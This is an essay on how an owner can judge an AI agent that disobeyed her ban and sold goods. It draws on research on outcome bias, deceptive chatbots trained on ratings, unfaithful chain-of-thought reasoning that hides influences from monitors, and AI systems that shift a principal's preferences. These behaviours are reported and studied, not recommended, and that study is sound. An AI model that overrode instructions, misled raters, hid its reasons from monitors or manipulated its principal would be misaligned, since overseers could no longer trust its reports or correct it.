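### Reviewing the choice before the result

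She can review the sale in four steps:

1. Establish what the agent knew, and when it knew it.
2. List the courses open to the agent, including asking her.
3. Decide what a reasonable agent would have concluded and done, and write the verdict down.
4. Look at the outcome.

In the first step, the owner needs to know when each piece of information reached the agent. If the second alarm sounded ten minutes after the buyer drove away, the agent sold on one alarm, whatever its report implies. The owner also needs to know where each piece of information came from. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) use simulated missions for an unmanned naval ship to work out what an AI agent must know to handle conflicting rules. In one mission, the ship learns that more merchant vessels now carry water cannons and can fend off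 pirates, which changes which vessel it should protect. The news comes in a memo from command, and Jones and colleagues doubt that the ship should give a random social media post the same weight.

Facts that the agent didn't know but could easily have discovered belong in the second step, because looking for them was one of its options. Suppose the two alarms shared a thermometer, so that $p$ was really 0.28 when the agent estimated it at 0.88. The sale was still justified if nothing suggested a shared thermometer, but if a wiring diagram hung beside the alarms, a reasonable agent would have read it before selling.

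The list should also include courses that the agent never considered. In another of Jones and colleagues' missions, the ship can both stop a pirate attack and inspect an unidentified object adrift in a shipping lane, although it seems to have to choose between them. It can send a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, then inspect it later. In the cold store, the agent will struggle to justify a sale if the neighbour had room for the crates, or if the agent never tried to ring.

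The third step takes more than checking the agent's arithmetic. The naval ship also searches for a sailor who has fallen overboard, and it must turn back before its fuel runs out. A policy that trades off rescues against safe returns will sometimes abandon a sailor whom the ship has already spotted, which most people would find unacceptable. Jones and colleagues found that a policy of never leaving a sailor once spotted did almost as well overall. They didn't survey anyone about what the ship should do, but it is hard to imagine a reviewer accepting a slightly better average as a reason to leave a visible sailor behind. The owner should likewise ask whether a reasonable agent would have thought her ban covered breakdowns, whether the gain was clear, and whether the agent had any sign that she would object to this buyer.

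### Justified and vindicated sales

The next table assumes that the agent couldn't reach the owner, the neighbour's store was full and the buyer wouldn't wait. The week counts come from the earlier 1,000-week comparison between an agent that sells on a single alarm and one that waits for two independent alarms.

| | The refrigeration had failed | The refrigeration was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sale after two alarms | Justified and vindicated: gains 60 (18 weeks) | Justified but not vindicated: loses 40 (2 or 3 weeks) |
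| Sale after one alarm | Unjustified but vindicated: gains 60 (19 weeks) | Unjustified and not vindicated: loses 40 (49 weeks) |

An owner who judged only by results would approve of 28% of the sales made after one alarm and condemn about 12% of those made after two.

She will probably find the justified sale of sound goods the hardest to accept, since the agent broke her ban and lost her 40. But it did the same thing for the same reasons in the 18 weeks when it saved her 60, and it couldn't tell those weeks apart from this one. She may be just as reluctant to criticise a sale made after one alarm if the compressor turns out to be dead. But an agent that keeps selling after one alarm will lose her an average of 12 each time.

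### How knowing the result affects the verdict

Psychologists have found two ways a result can distort a review. Hindsight bias makes the result seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem better after a good result and worse after a bad one, even when the reviewer knows exactly how likely each result was.

Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiment on hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. *Hindsight bias*, a LessWrong post that credits the experiment to a related paper, describes five groups of students. Four groups each read that a different outcome had occurred: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. The fifth read no outcome. All five then estimated how likely they would have thought each outcome beforehand.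 People gave a higher probability to the outcome they believed had happened, by 11% on average according to MediaCat's *I knew it all along*.

People who had been told the answer also had trouble setting it aside. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) recounts that when Fischhoff asked them what others without the answer would have said, their estimates were still too high. Knowing the answer changed which facts in the story seemed relevant to them. If the 11% means percentage points, a reviewer who knows that the compressor was dead might think one alarm made a breakdown 39% likely instead of the correct 28%, which is almost enough to make the sale look sensible.

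Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 study have had mixed results, so the size of the effect looks much less certain than its fame suggests. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues found the bias again in 2021 with 890 participants. The other two attempts failed. Seda and colleagues made one of them in 2025 and concluded that the experiment has low replicability. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's paper, still describes the bias as a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they had to learn.

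The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

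Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect how a decision is judged. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven showed the bias too. Four of the eight said they hadn't considered outcomes, yet all four had given higher average ratings to decisions that turned out well.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something the description left out. So in a later experiment, Baron and Hershey used money gambles and told people to assume a fair roulette wheel decided the outcome. One man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200 instead, they rated him at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So an agent that obeys the ban isn't safe from outcome bias either. If the goods spoil,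 the owner may conclude that the agent should have sold them, even if no alarm sounded.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. When the patient made the decision himself, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. These differences are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Unlike the students in 1988, most participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it shouldn't, and even their ratings were higher when the operation succeeded. The replication used a single medical story and had no group that saw no outcome, so we can't tell from it whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

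If people show the bias while believing that they don't, an owner who already knows the result can't rely on her own effort to ignore it. She can give the agent's record to somebody who hasn't heard what the engineer found. That person should also get some sales that went well and some weeks when the agent held the goods, because a reviewer who sees only disasters will soon guess that each case ended badly. If no such person is available, the owner can at least go through the agent's reasons before she judges the decision. Aiyer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people show less outcome bias when their attention is first drawn to the decision-maker's intentions.

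### Legal rules against hindsight

American courts apply a similar rule to company directors. Under Delaware's version of the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company's interests. A shareholder who can't rebut that presumption will normally lose, however badly the decision turned out.

The rule doesn't protect careless decisions that seem to turn out well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute presentation by its chief executive. The price was well above the shares' market price, but Delaware's supreme court held that the directors had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves.

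The owner of the cold store should adopt the rule's approach to hindsight but not its presumption in the decision-maker's favour. Directors get that presumption for decisions that company law leaves to them, whereas she had told her agent not to sell. Because the agent broke that instruction, it should have to show that it had good reason. A commission on the sale would weaken its position further, just as directors can lose the presumption if they have a personal stake in a deal.

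A rule from the law of war addresses necessity, which is closer to what the agent would be claiming. In late 1944, General Lothar Rendulic commanded German troops retreating through northern Norway. He expected Soviet forces to pursue them, and his troops laid waste to the province of Finnmark. In 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction could well seem unnecessary in retrospect, but held that it had to judge the situation as it had appeared to Rendulic at the time. It acquitted him of the charge concerning the destruction and convicted him of other crimes.

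The Rendulic rule doesn't excuse every sincere mistake. The tribunal wanted facts that could justify the act once the commander had considered all the factors and possibilities. The rule would do little to excuse an agent that ignored a working thermometer, or a neighbour with an empty store. It also doesn't decide who should bear the loss. The acquittal did nothing to compensate the people of Finnmark, and an owner can accept that her agent was justified and still be 40 worse off.

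### What results can show

Results are still useful to a reviewer who doesn't know what the agent knew. Suppose there is no record of the alarms, and the owner thinks her agent is equally likely to be careful, selling only on two alarms, or hasty, selling on one. If she learns that it sold sound goods, she should now think it about 95% likely to be hasty, because a hasty agent makes 20 times as many needless sales. If she learns instead that the refrigeration had failed, the probability that the agent is hasty rises only from 50% to 51%, since both kinds of agent catch nearly all the real breakdowns.

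Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes, and think outcomes are most informative when the decision-maker knew much that the judge doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. But once the owner has a reliable log showing two alarms, she no longer has to guess what the agent knew.

A run of results can also test the agent's estimates. If $p$ really is 0.88 after two alarms, the chance of three needless sales in a row is less than 1 in 500. An owner who sees three in a row has reason to suspect that the alarms share a fault. She would then expect the agent to treat two alarms as weaker evidence, but that wouldn't make the earlier sales unjustified unless the agent should have noticed the pattern before she did.

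Research on training AI systems offers a stronger case for looking at results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's answers and the system learns to earn high ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this can teach a system to mislead its raters. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. In one of their examples, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claims that two of them do.

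In their remedy, hindsight simulation, a second model simulates what the customer would do and what would follow, such as buying the television and finding that it isn't 8K. The evaluator sees this simulation before giving a rating. The simulation needn't be perfectly accurate. As long as the chatbot's words can't distort the simulated consequences of a given purchase, raising false hopes won't improve its rating.

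Liang and colleagues used language models in place of the evaluators during training, then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people. A purchase scored −1 if it didn't meet the buyer's requirement and up to 1 if it did, depending on the price. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
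| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at the time, so their immediate ratings would have done little to reveal the difference. Similarly, an owner who judges a sale only by the agent's report may approve a poor decision because the report is persuasive.

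However, the chatbot could see a table of every product's features, and the customer couldn't. When the chatbot promised 8K and the customer ended up with the wrong television, the result revealed a false statement rather than bad luck. The agent in the cold store, by contrast, didn't know whether the compressor had failed. Training also averages over thousands of cases, so a few lucky or unlucky ones matter little, while the owner may have only one sale to judge. Liang and colleagues themselves warn that a simple simulation may not be enough when the consequences unfold over many stages.

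To avoid judging the agent by its luck, the owner can borrow their method and imagine many weeks in which the agent had the same evidence. Selling every time after two alarms would have gained her an average of 48 a week, while selling every time after one alarm would have lost her an average of 12. She can then consider the range of outcomes the agent's choice could have had, without giving special weight to the one that happened.

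If she has a trustworthy record of a single sale, she should judge that sale by the evidence the agent had. She should use results to check whether the agent's estimates are accurate over many sales, and whether it told her the truth about things it could see. If it reported that the crates were warm but the thermometer log shows they were cold, it can't excuse the report as bad luck.

### Keeping the money without approving of the sale

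The owner also has to decide whether to ratify the sale. To ratify it, she must learn the facts and then adopt an act that the agent had no authority to take. This is separate from deciding whether the agent was justified. If the agent sold after one alarm and the compressor was dead, the owner will be glad to keep the 60, and she can ratify the sale while telling the agent that it should never have made it.

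DeMott illustrates the difference with a literary agent who acts outside an author's instructions. The author may adopt the unauthorised act even if the agent was wrong to do it. The author may also be tempted to wait for the outcome before deciding whether to blame the agent. Suppose the agent signs with a publisher the author had ruled out. The author can praise the agent's initiative if the book sells well, or complain about the broken instruction if it fails, even though the agent made the same choice with the same information in both cases.

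The owner of the cold store would also be tempted to wait in this way. She could keep the gain from every sale that rescued her goods and charge the agent 40 for every needless one. At $p = 0.88$, the agent would then expect to lose 4.8 on a sale worth 48 to her on average. An agent that cared about its own account would let the goods spoil. Recording a verdict before the engineer arrives protects the agent from these charges and keeps the owner from ending up with an agent that never dares to act.

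She can still take her time over ratifying if the law and the buyer allow it, since she may reasonably want to know what she is adopting. She may ratify for reasons that have little to do with the agent's conduct, for example because she wants to keep a good customer or because the crates are already on a ship. Even in law, accepting the deal doesn't always clear the agent, since under the American Law Institute's rules an agent can't rely on a ratification against a principal who ratified only to avoid a loss.

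### Making the agent defend its choice

Besides supplying records for the review, the agent could have to answer challenges. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Singh, IJCAI 2023) proposes this for AI agents that depart from laws, policies or other norms. It adapts the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that anyone who makes a public claim can be challenged on whether the claim is true, whether the speaker is sincere and whether the claim is right in its social setting. The paper's example is a self-driving car that crosses to the wrong side of the road and says it was avoiding a collision.

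| Challenge | The car | The cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Is there evidence that a collision was imminent? | Did two independent alarms sound, and was the owner out of reach? |
| Sincerity | Did the car believe that it was about to crash? | Did the agent sell because of the alarms, or for the commission? |
| Norms | Was it wise to risk several head-on collisions to avoid a minor one? | Was a sale acceptable given the ban and the other courses open? |

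In this scheme, an agent argues that it ought to protect its client's interest, that departing from the norm is one way to do so, and that it should therefore depart from the norm. The conclusion doesn't follow strictly from the premises, so the strength of the argument depends mostly on the answers to the challenges. In the cold store, the agent can make the same argument after one alarm or two, and only the answers to the challenges change.

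The challenges catch different faults. Singh and Singh imagine a volunteer who helps poor clients apply for mortgages and overstates a client's income so that the client can buy an expensive house. The volunteer may sincerely want to help, but the defence fails on the facts because the loan could trap the client in unaffordable payments. Singh and Singh think the same lie could pass all three challenges if the volunteer told it to offset a bank's bias against minorities. That seems too generous, because the client would still owe the larger payments if the volunteer had misjudged the bias.

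If the defence has to survive all three challenges, as Singh and Singh suggest it should in principle, the challenge about facts needs careful wording. If the owner asks, "Had the refrigeration failed?", she is judging by hindsight, and the agent fails the test even when it had good reason to sell goods that turned out to be sound. She should ask what evidence of failure the agent had when it sold. For the car, a reviewer should likewise ask what its sensors showed, even if the other driver later says that he was about to brake.

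Singh and Singh base their criteria on court decisions rather than surveys, because litigants have real stakes and contest every point. One of these decisions is *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case from 1908. Ploof, caught in a storm with his family, tied his boat to a private dock, and the dock owner's employee cast it off. The court held that necessity justified the mooring. The decision supports the idea that an emergency can excuse a breach, but Ploof was saving his own family and had no principal. Singh and Singh also propose their framework without testing whether agents that argue their case make better decisions or get fairer reviews.

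Agents might just become better at arguing. The chatbot that promised an 8K television was good at satisfying people who couldn't check what it said. The owner should compare each answer with something the agent didn't write, such as the alarm log or her own list of missed calls. She should also ask the agent to defend its choice before either of them knows what the engineer found, so it can't fit its argument to the result.

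## What the principal cannot check afterwards

An owner who wants to judge the sale by what the agent knew must first find that out. By Sunday, some of the evidence may be gone, and some may be too technical for her to follow. She would also like to know what would have happened if the agent had obeyed her, but no record can show that directly.

### What would have happened otherwise

Selling the goods leaves the compressor in place, so an engineer can open it on Monday. If it is dead, the owner knows that it failed, but not whether it failed before Thursday's sale or on Saturday, after two false alarms. A thermometer that stores the time of each reading would show which.

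When no accident follows an override, the principal can't tell from the outcome whether the override prevented one. Suppose Singh and Singh's self-driving car crosses to the wrong side of the road and gets safely past a van. The reviewer sees two undamaged vehicles whether the swerve prevented a crash or the van's driver was about to brake anyway. The car's sensor records can't show what the driver would have done a second later.

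An override can also destroy evidence the principal would need to judge it. Suppose the owner had banned repairs instead of sales, and the agent replaced the compressor and let the mechanic take the old one away. The store is now cold, but it would also be cold if the old compressor had been fine, so the owner can't tell from the temperature whether the repair was needed. The agent could easily have prevented this by keeping the old compressor and photographing the thermometer before the mechanic started work.

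If the cold store holds 100 crates, the agent can sell 99 and leave one for the owner to open on Sunday, so she can see what would have happened to the rest. At $p = 0.88$, that crate is worth 0.12 on average in the store and 0.6 if sold, so leaving it there costs her 0.48. This only works when the agent can divide the risk, which a car can't do when it has to avoid a collision.

Where the agent can't hold anything back, the reviewer can compare many similar cases. Suppose 30% of cars in this position crash if they stay in their lane, and 5% crash if they swerve. Swerving then prevents about 25 crashes in every 100 cases, but nobody can tell whether a particular swerve prevented one. The comparison assumes the two groups of cars faced the same danger. If cars swerve only in the worst situations, swerving will look less useful than it is. If every car learns to swerve, there will be no new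 data on cars that stay in their lane.

### The agent's own explanation

If the agent is an AI system, the owner may have a written record of how it reached its decision. Language models called reasoning models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. She might hope to learn from these steps whether the agent sold because of the alarms or because of its commission.

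Researchers test such records by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with multiple-choice questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so the owner can't assume that a detailed account is complete. When further training made models use hints more often to earn reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

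Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

These rates determine how much the owner can learn from silence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the commission drove the sale, and the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it. If such agents mention a decisive influence 25% of the time, and never mention one that played no part, the chance falls only to

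$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5} \approx 0.43$$

If they mention it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 9%. So she would need to know how often her own agent mentions it in decisions like this one before she could infer much from its silence. A rate measured on exam questions may not apply to decisions about selling perishable goods.

The principal should at least ask for the agent's reasoning as well as its final report. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their answers. Keyword searches are crude, since a model may mention a hint without saying it relied on it, but the gap is large.

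A model may also be more likely to leave out an influence that looks helpful than one that looks harmful. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. An agent like that might warn the owner about a buyer's suspicious remark but fail to mention the neighbour's tip that persuaded it to sell.

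*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to a question and its reverse. An agent would show this fault if it argued that the left-hand crates were warmer than the right-hand ones, then argued the opposite just as fluently when someone reversed the question. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

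### When the model needs its reasoning

Emmons and colleagues made a more hopeful argument in 2025, that models leave hints unmentioned because the questions are easy. A model that can answer without writing anything down may reach its answer first and add the reasoning afterwards. On a harder problem, it would have to work out the answer in writing, where a reader could see it.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested it on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. They counted written reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. Then they compared how often the model gave the answer when the question included a particular fact, such as a patient's sex, and when it didn't. If those rates are $p_{11}$ and $p_{01}$, at least this fraction of the answers given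 with the fact present must have depended on it:

$$R = \frac{p_{11} - p_{01}}{p_{11}}$$

For example, if a model diagnoses a disease correctly 40% of the time when given a particular fact and 30% of the time without it, the fact influenced at least a quarter of the correct diagnoses the model made with it. The share may be higher, because the fact may also have influenced diagnoses the model could have reached without it.

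On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed written reasoning, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in what the models wrote. Bürger and colleagues explain how this could happen. A model may need to write out a conversion of the laboratory values, for instance, but can then take the patient's age into account in a single unwritten step.

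They expect, but haven't shown, that an influence becomes visible if the model needs many consecutive steps to work out its effect. If they are right, an owner who reads the agent's reasoning would have a fair chance of finding an elaborate plan to cheat her, but might find no trace of a slight preference for selling, which is the more likely problem if the agent earns a commission. The experiments used harmless tasks as a stand-in for misbehaviour, and the main results come from fairly small models, so they show that the hopeful argument can fail, but not how often it fails for the strongest agents.

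Recent evidence on a much stronger model isn't reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. However, OpenAI's concern about evasion is based largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions.

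But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar decline in tests without any such instruction. A second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done. It generally did worse than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less and often omitted or played down evidence the second model needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but remained on one set of health questions. In those, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

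A reader who saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with the earlier model. This was partly a real improvement, since in two of the tests Astra's final answers more often cited the information that had influenced them, and partly the result of Astra hiding forbidden acts less skilfully in another test. Readers who could see the reasoning still did substantially better than readers who could see only actions, so the owner should keep the reasoning, but she can't treat it as complete. OpenAI likewise concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

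### What logs and saved inputs add

The owner can check part of the agent's explanation against records that the agent didn't write.

| Record | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and thermometer logs | What the equipment showed, and when | Whether the agent looked |
| A log of every reading and file the agent opened | What reached the agent before the sale | How much weight the agent gave it |
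| The telephone company's records | Whether the agent tried to ring her | Whether it hoped she wouldn't answer |
| The agent's written reasoning | What the agent wrote before acting | Any influence it left out |
| Saved inputs and the version of the model | How often a change in the inputs would change the decision | What decided this particular sale |

If the system numbers every log entry, a deleted reading leaves a visible gap. A log of what the agent opened can also reveal that it avoided looking at something. If the agent normally checks the thermometer every hour but didn't check it in the three hours before the sale, the log will show missed checks that no report would have mentioned, and the owner can ask about them.

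Saved inputs allow an experiment she could never run on a human agent. She can give the same model the same alarms, messages and instructions 100 times with the commission and 100 times without it. If it sells 80 times with the commission and 60 times without, then at least 20 of the 80 sales depended on the commission. This requires everything the agent saw, including web pages that may have changed since Thursday, and access to the same version of the model. The agent might also behave differently if it recognises the rerun as a test.

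Even a perfect rerun shows the owner only how often the fact changes her agent's answers. The comparison doesn't show which individual answers depended on the fact, so Bürger and colleagues make claims only about groups of responses. The owner would learn that her agent gives commissions too much weight, which is useful, but she still couldn't say whether it would have sold on Thursday without one.

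### Evidence that the owner can't judge

Suppose the agent based its estimate of 0.88 on vibrations in the compressor instead of on two alarms. The owner has every reading, unaltered, but she can't tell whether a worn bearing or a passing lorry caused the vibrations, so more logs won't help her check the estimate.

An owner can ask an expert to judge an agent's overrides, but when most overrides are justified, even a usually accurate expert can be wrong about many of those he condemns. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 overrides were justified, and an engineer judges each one correctly nine times out of ten. He will condemn 9 of the 10 unjustified overrides and 9 of the 90 justified ones, so half of his condemnations will be wrong. If the owner acts only when a second, equally accurate engineer independently agrees, the two will both condemn about 8 of the unjustified overrides and about 1 of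 the justified ones, so roughly 90% of their shared condemnations will be right.

An AI system can do the reviewing more cheaply, but automated reviewers can disagree widely about the same evidence. When Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases, their estimates of how often models acknowledged a hint differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a wish to please the user, two of the methods agreed barely more than chance, scoring 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An owner who relied on one method would get a precise figure that might depend as much on the reviewer as on her agent's behavior.

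Automated reviewers can also get simple facts wrong. In one of OpenAI's tests, a reviewing model checked whether an agent had acted without the confirmation it needed. It missed two violations by GPT-5.6 Sol because it mixed up details such as whether approval had come before or after the agent ran some code. The judgment of an override may depend entirely on the order of events, so the owner should take that order from the timestamps and not from a reviewer's summary.

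Debate can also help her. One AI system argues that the sale was justified, another argues that it wasn't, and she decides between them. She doesn't have to understand every reading, because the second system has a reason to find the weakest step in the first one's argument and show it to her. It might point out that the sensor recorded the same vibrations every morning when a delivery lorry arrived, which she can check against the delivery times. But a debate can't supply a reading that nobody recorded, and if the decisive point is too technical for her, she may choose the more persuasive system even if it's wrong.

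She can sometimes avoid the technical question by asking for a prediction. If the agent says that a bearing has failed, it can also say which one and what the engineer will find when he opens the compressor. She doesn't need to understand vibrations to see whether the prediction comes true. This works best if the agent makes the prediction before anyone looks and if a sound compressor would be unlikely to match it, as it could match "the engineer will find some wear".

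### When the owner has changed her mind

So far the owner has known what she wanted, even when she couldn't check what had happened. But an override can also change what she wants. Suppose she had promised the crates to an old friend and banned the agent from selling them so that she could keep her promise. The agent sold them, and she spent the money on a market stall that she now loves. She says she is glad the agent disobeyed her.

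Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why such gladness may be reasonable without showing that the choice was right. People often decide by imagining how they will feel later. Harman chose to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she knew she would be glad of it the next day, which seems sensible. But a fourteen-year-old girl could reason the same way about having a child. She would love the child and reasonably be glad she had him, although she should have waited until she was older.

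Harman calls the principle behind this reasoning Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position to judge by then, you should have that preference now. Harman thinks the girl's case refutes it. Her later preference is reasonable because she loves a particular child, but at fourteen she doesn't yet love him, so she doesn't have that reason to prefer having him. If she waits, she will love a different child and be glad she waited. Since she would be glad either way, she can't use her future gladness to decide.

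Harman accepts appeals to later feelings when they indicate which choice is best in the ways the person should care about. The owner's gladness is good evidence for the agent's choice if it comes from learning that the compressor had failed and that her friend no longer wanted the crates, but poor evidence if it comes from her attachment to the stall. She could ask herself whether she would have approved on Monday if she had known all the facts but had never seen the stall.

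### Whether later consent can justify interference

An older dispute concerns whether a person's later consent can justify interfering with her for her own good. Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see that they were right. Rosemary Carter developed the idea in 1977. Critics including Donald VanDeVeer and Tziporah Kasachkoff attacked it so effectively that few philosophers still took it seriously when Chwang tried to revive it in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009).

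Chwang's most useful point for the owner is that gratitude isn't consent. He discusses VanDeVeer's example of a man who misses a flight because a gang knocks him unconscious. Everyone on the flight dies. The man is glad he wasn't on the plane, but he may still think the gang wronged him and demand compensation. On Chwang's account, consenting to what somebody did means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim against them. The owner can therefore be delighted with her stall and still hold the agent responsible for breaking her ban.

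Three of the objections matter for overrides.

- **She may never get the chance to consent.** VanDeVeer objects that she could die first, which would make the rightness of the interference depend on luck. Chwang replies that if an act is judged by reasonable expectations, the agent needs only good grounds to expect her consent, whatever happens afterwards.
- **She may change her mind again.** Kasachkoff asks what to say about someone who is grateful for an intervention and later comes to regret it. Chwang answers that people also waver before an act, so the puzzle isn't special to later consent. He doesn't claim to have solved it.
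- **The agent may produce the consent itself.** A scientist who brainwashes people into approving of what he did to them hasn't justified it. Chwang agrees, and says that consent doesn't count if the act caused it by bypassing the person's reason. But he leaves open exactly which causes are acceptable.

Chwang generally tries to show that every objection to later consent applies equally to consent given in advance. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks later consent can never count, but it is less help to an agent that disobeys. His clearest example is John Stuart Mill's man who steps onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. That man hasn't told anyone not to stop him, whereas the owner, while calm and with time to think, told the agent not to sell. Chwang also allows that in some matters, such as sex, a refusal outweighs consent given at another time.

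In *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, Davies looks for a justification of paternalism that doesn't depend on a hunch that the person is incompetent. He argues that where someone's values will change significantly, some of the main objections to interfering with her lose their force. But if the interference itself changes her values, relying on this argument seems risky, because the agent could help cause the change it uses to justify interfering.

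### Agents that influence the judge

This risk is greater when the agent deals with her every day. Suppose it sold the crates on Thursday and then sent her a string of messages about how unreliable her friend was. By Sunday, she no longer cares about her promise. She is still the principal, and she sincerely approves of the sale because it is worth 60 to her under her Sunday preferences, although it was worth −40 under her Monday ones.

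Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalize this problem by extending the standard model of step-by-step decisions so that a person's preferences can change over time and in response to what the AI does. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new preferences each further exposure is worth 100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them breaks even after two exposures and comes out ahead after three, so it has an incentive to convert him.

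They compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences should count, and find that each either leaves the AI with reasons to exert undesirable influence or makes it too cautious. Four of them give the following verdicts on the sale, assuming the owner would have kept her promise if the agent hadn't sent its messages.

| Preferences used to judge the sale | Verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had on Monday | Against | They can lock her into views that she has good reason to outgrow |
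| Those she has on Sunday | For | They reward the agent for changing her mind |
| Those she would have had on Sunday without the agent's influence | Against | They give no credit for helping her to improve her views |
| All the preferences she could come to have | Against | They may leave doing nothing as the only acceptable course |

Most reviews use her preferences on Sunday, because she is the one reviewing. Carroll and colleagues say this gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. They think common ways of training language models come close to doing the same, since people rate a model's answer after it has had the chance to sway them.

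The strictest standard is one of their own proposals. A course of action $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

If the owner keeps to this standard and treats following the ban as doing nothing, she should approve of a sale only if she would have approved of it on both Sunday and Monday. A rescue of goods she wanted to keep for their value would pass, provided she judges by what the agent could expect at the time, but the sale that broke her promise would fail. This seems a sensible default for an agent that broke an explicit order, though it would be too strict for a teacher or therapist, whose job may be to change what people want.

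She can write down on Monday what she cares about and why, somewhere the agent can't edit, and reread it before she judges the sale. She can also ask someone the agent has never contacted to read the alarm log before reading the agent's messages. Even with both precautions, she can't find out what she would have wanted on Sunday if the agent had stayed silent.

### Too few cases

Even if the owner has solved all these problems and can judge every override correctly, she may have too few overrides to know how good her agent is. Suppose she has reviewed 30 and found none unjustified. An agent whose overrides are unjustified with probability $r$ has a $(1-r)^{30}$ chance of producing that record. This chance is 5% when $r$ is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence she can't rule out that up to about one override in ten is unjustified.

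| Overrides reviewed, none of them bad | Highest rate of bad overrides still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

These figures assume that the cases are independent and that she spots every bad override. If she spots only half of them, the true rate of bad overrides could be as high as about 19% even after 30 overrides with no bad ones found. If all 30 happened during the same power cut, she has evidence only of how the agent behaves in that situation.

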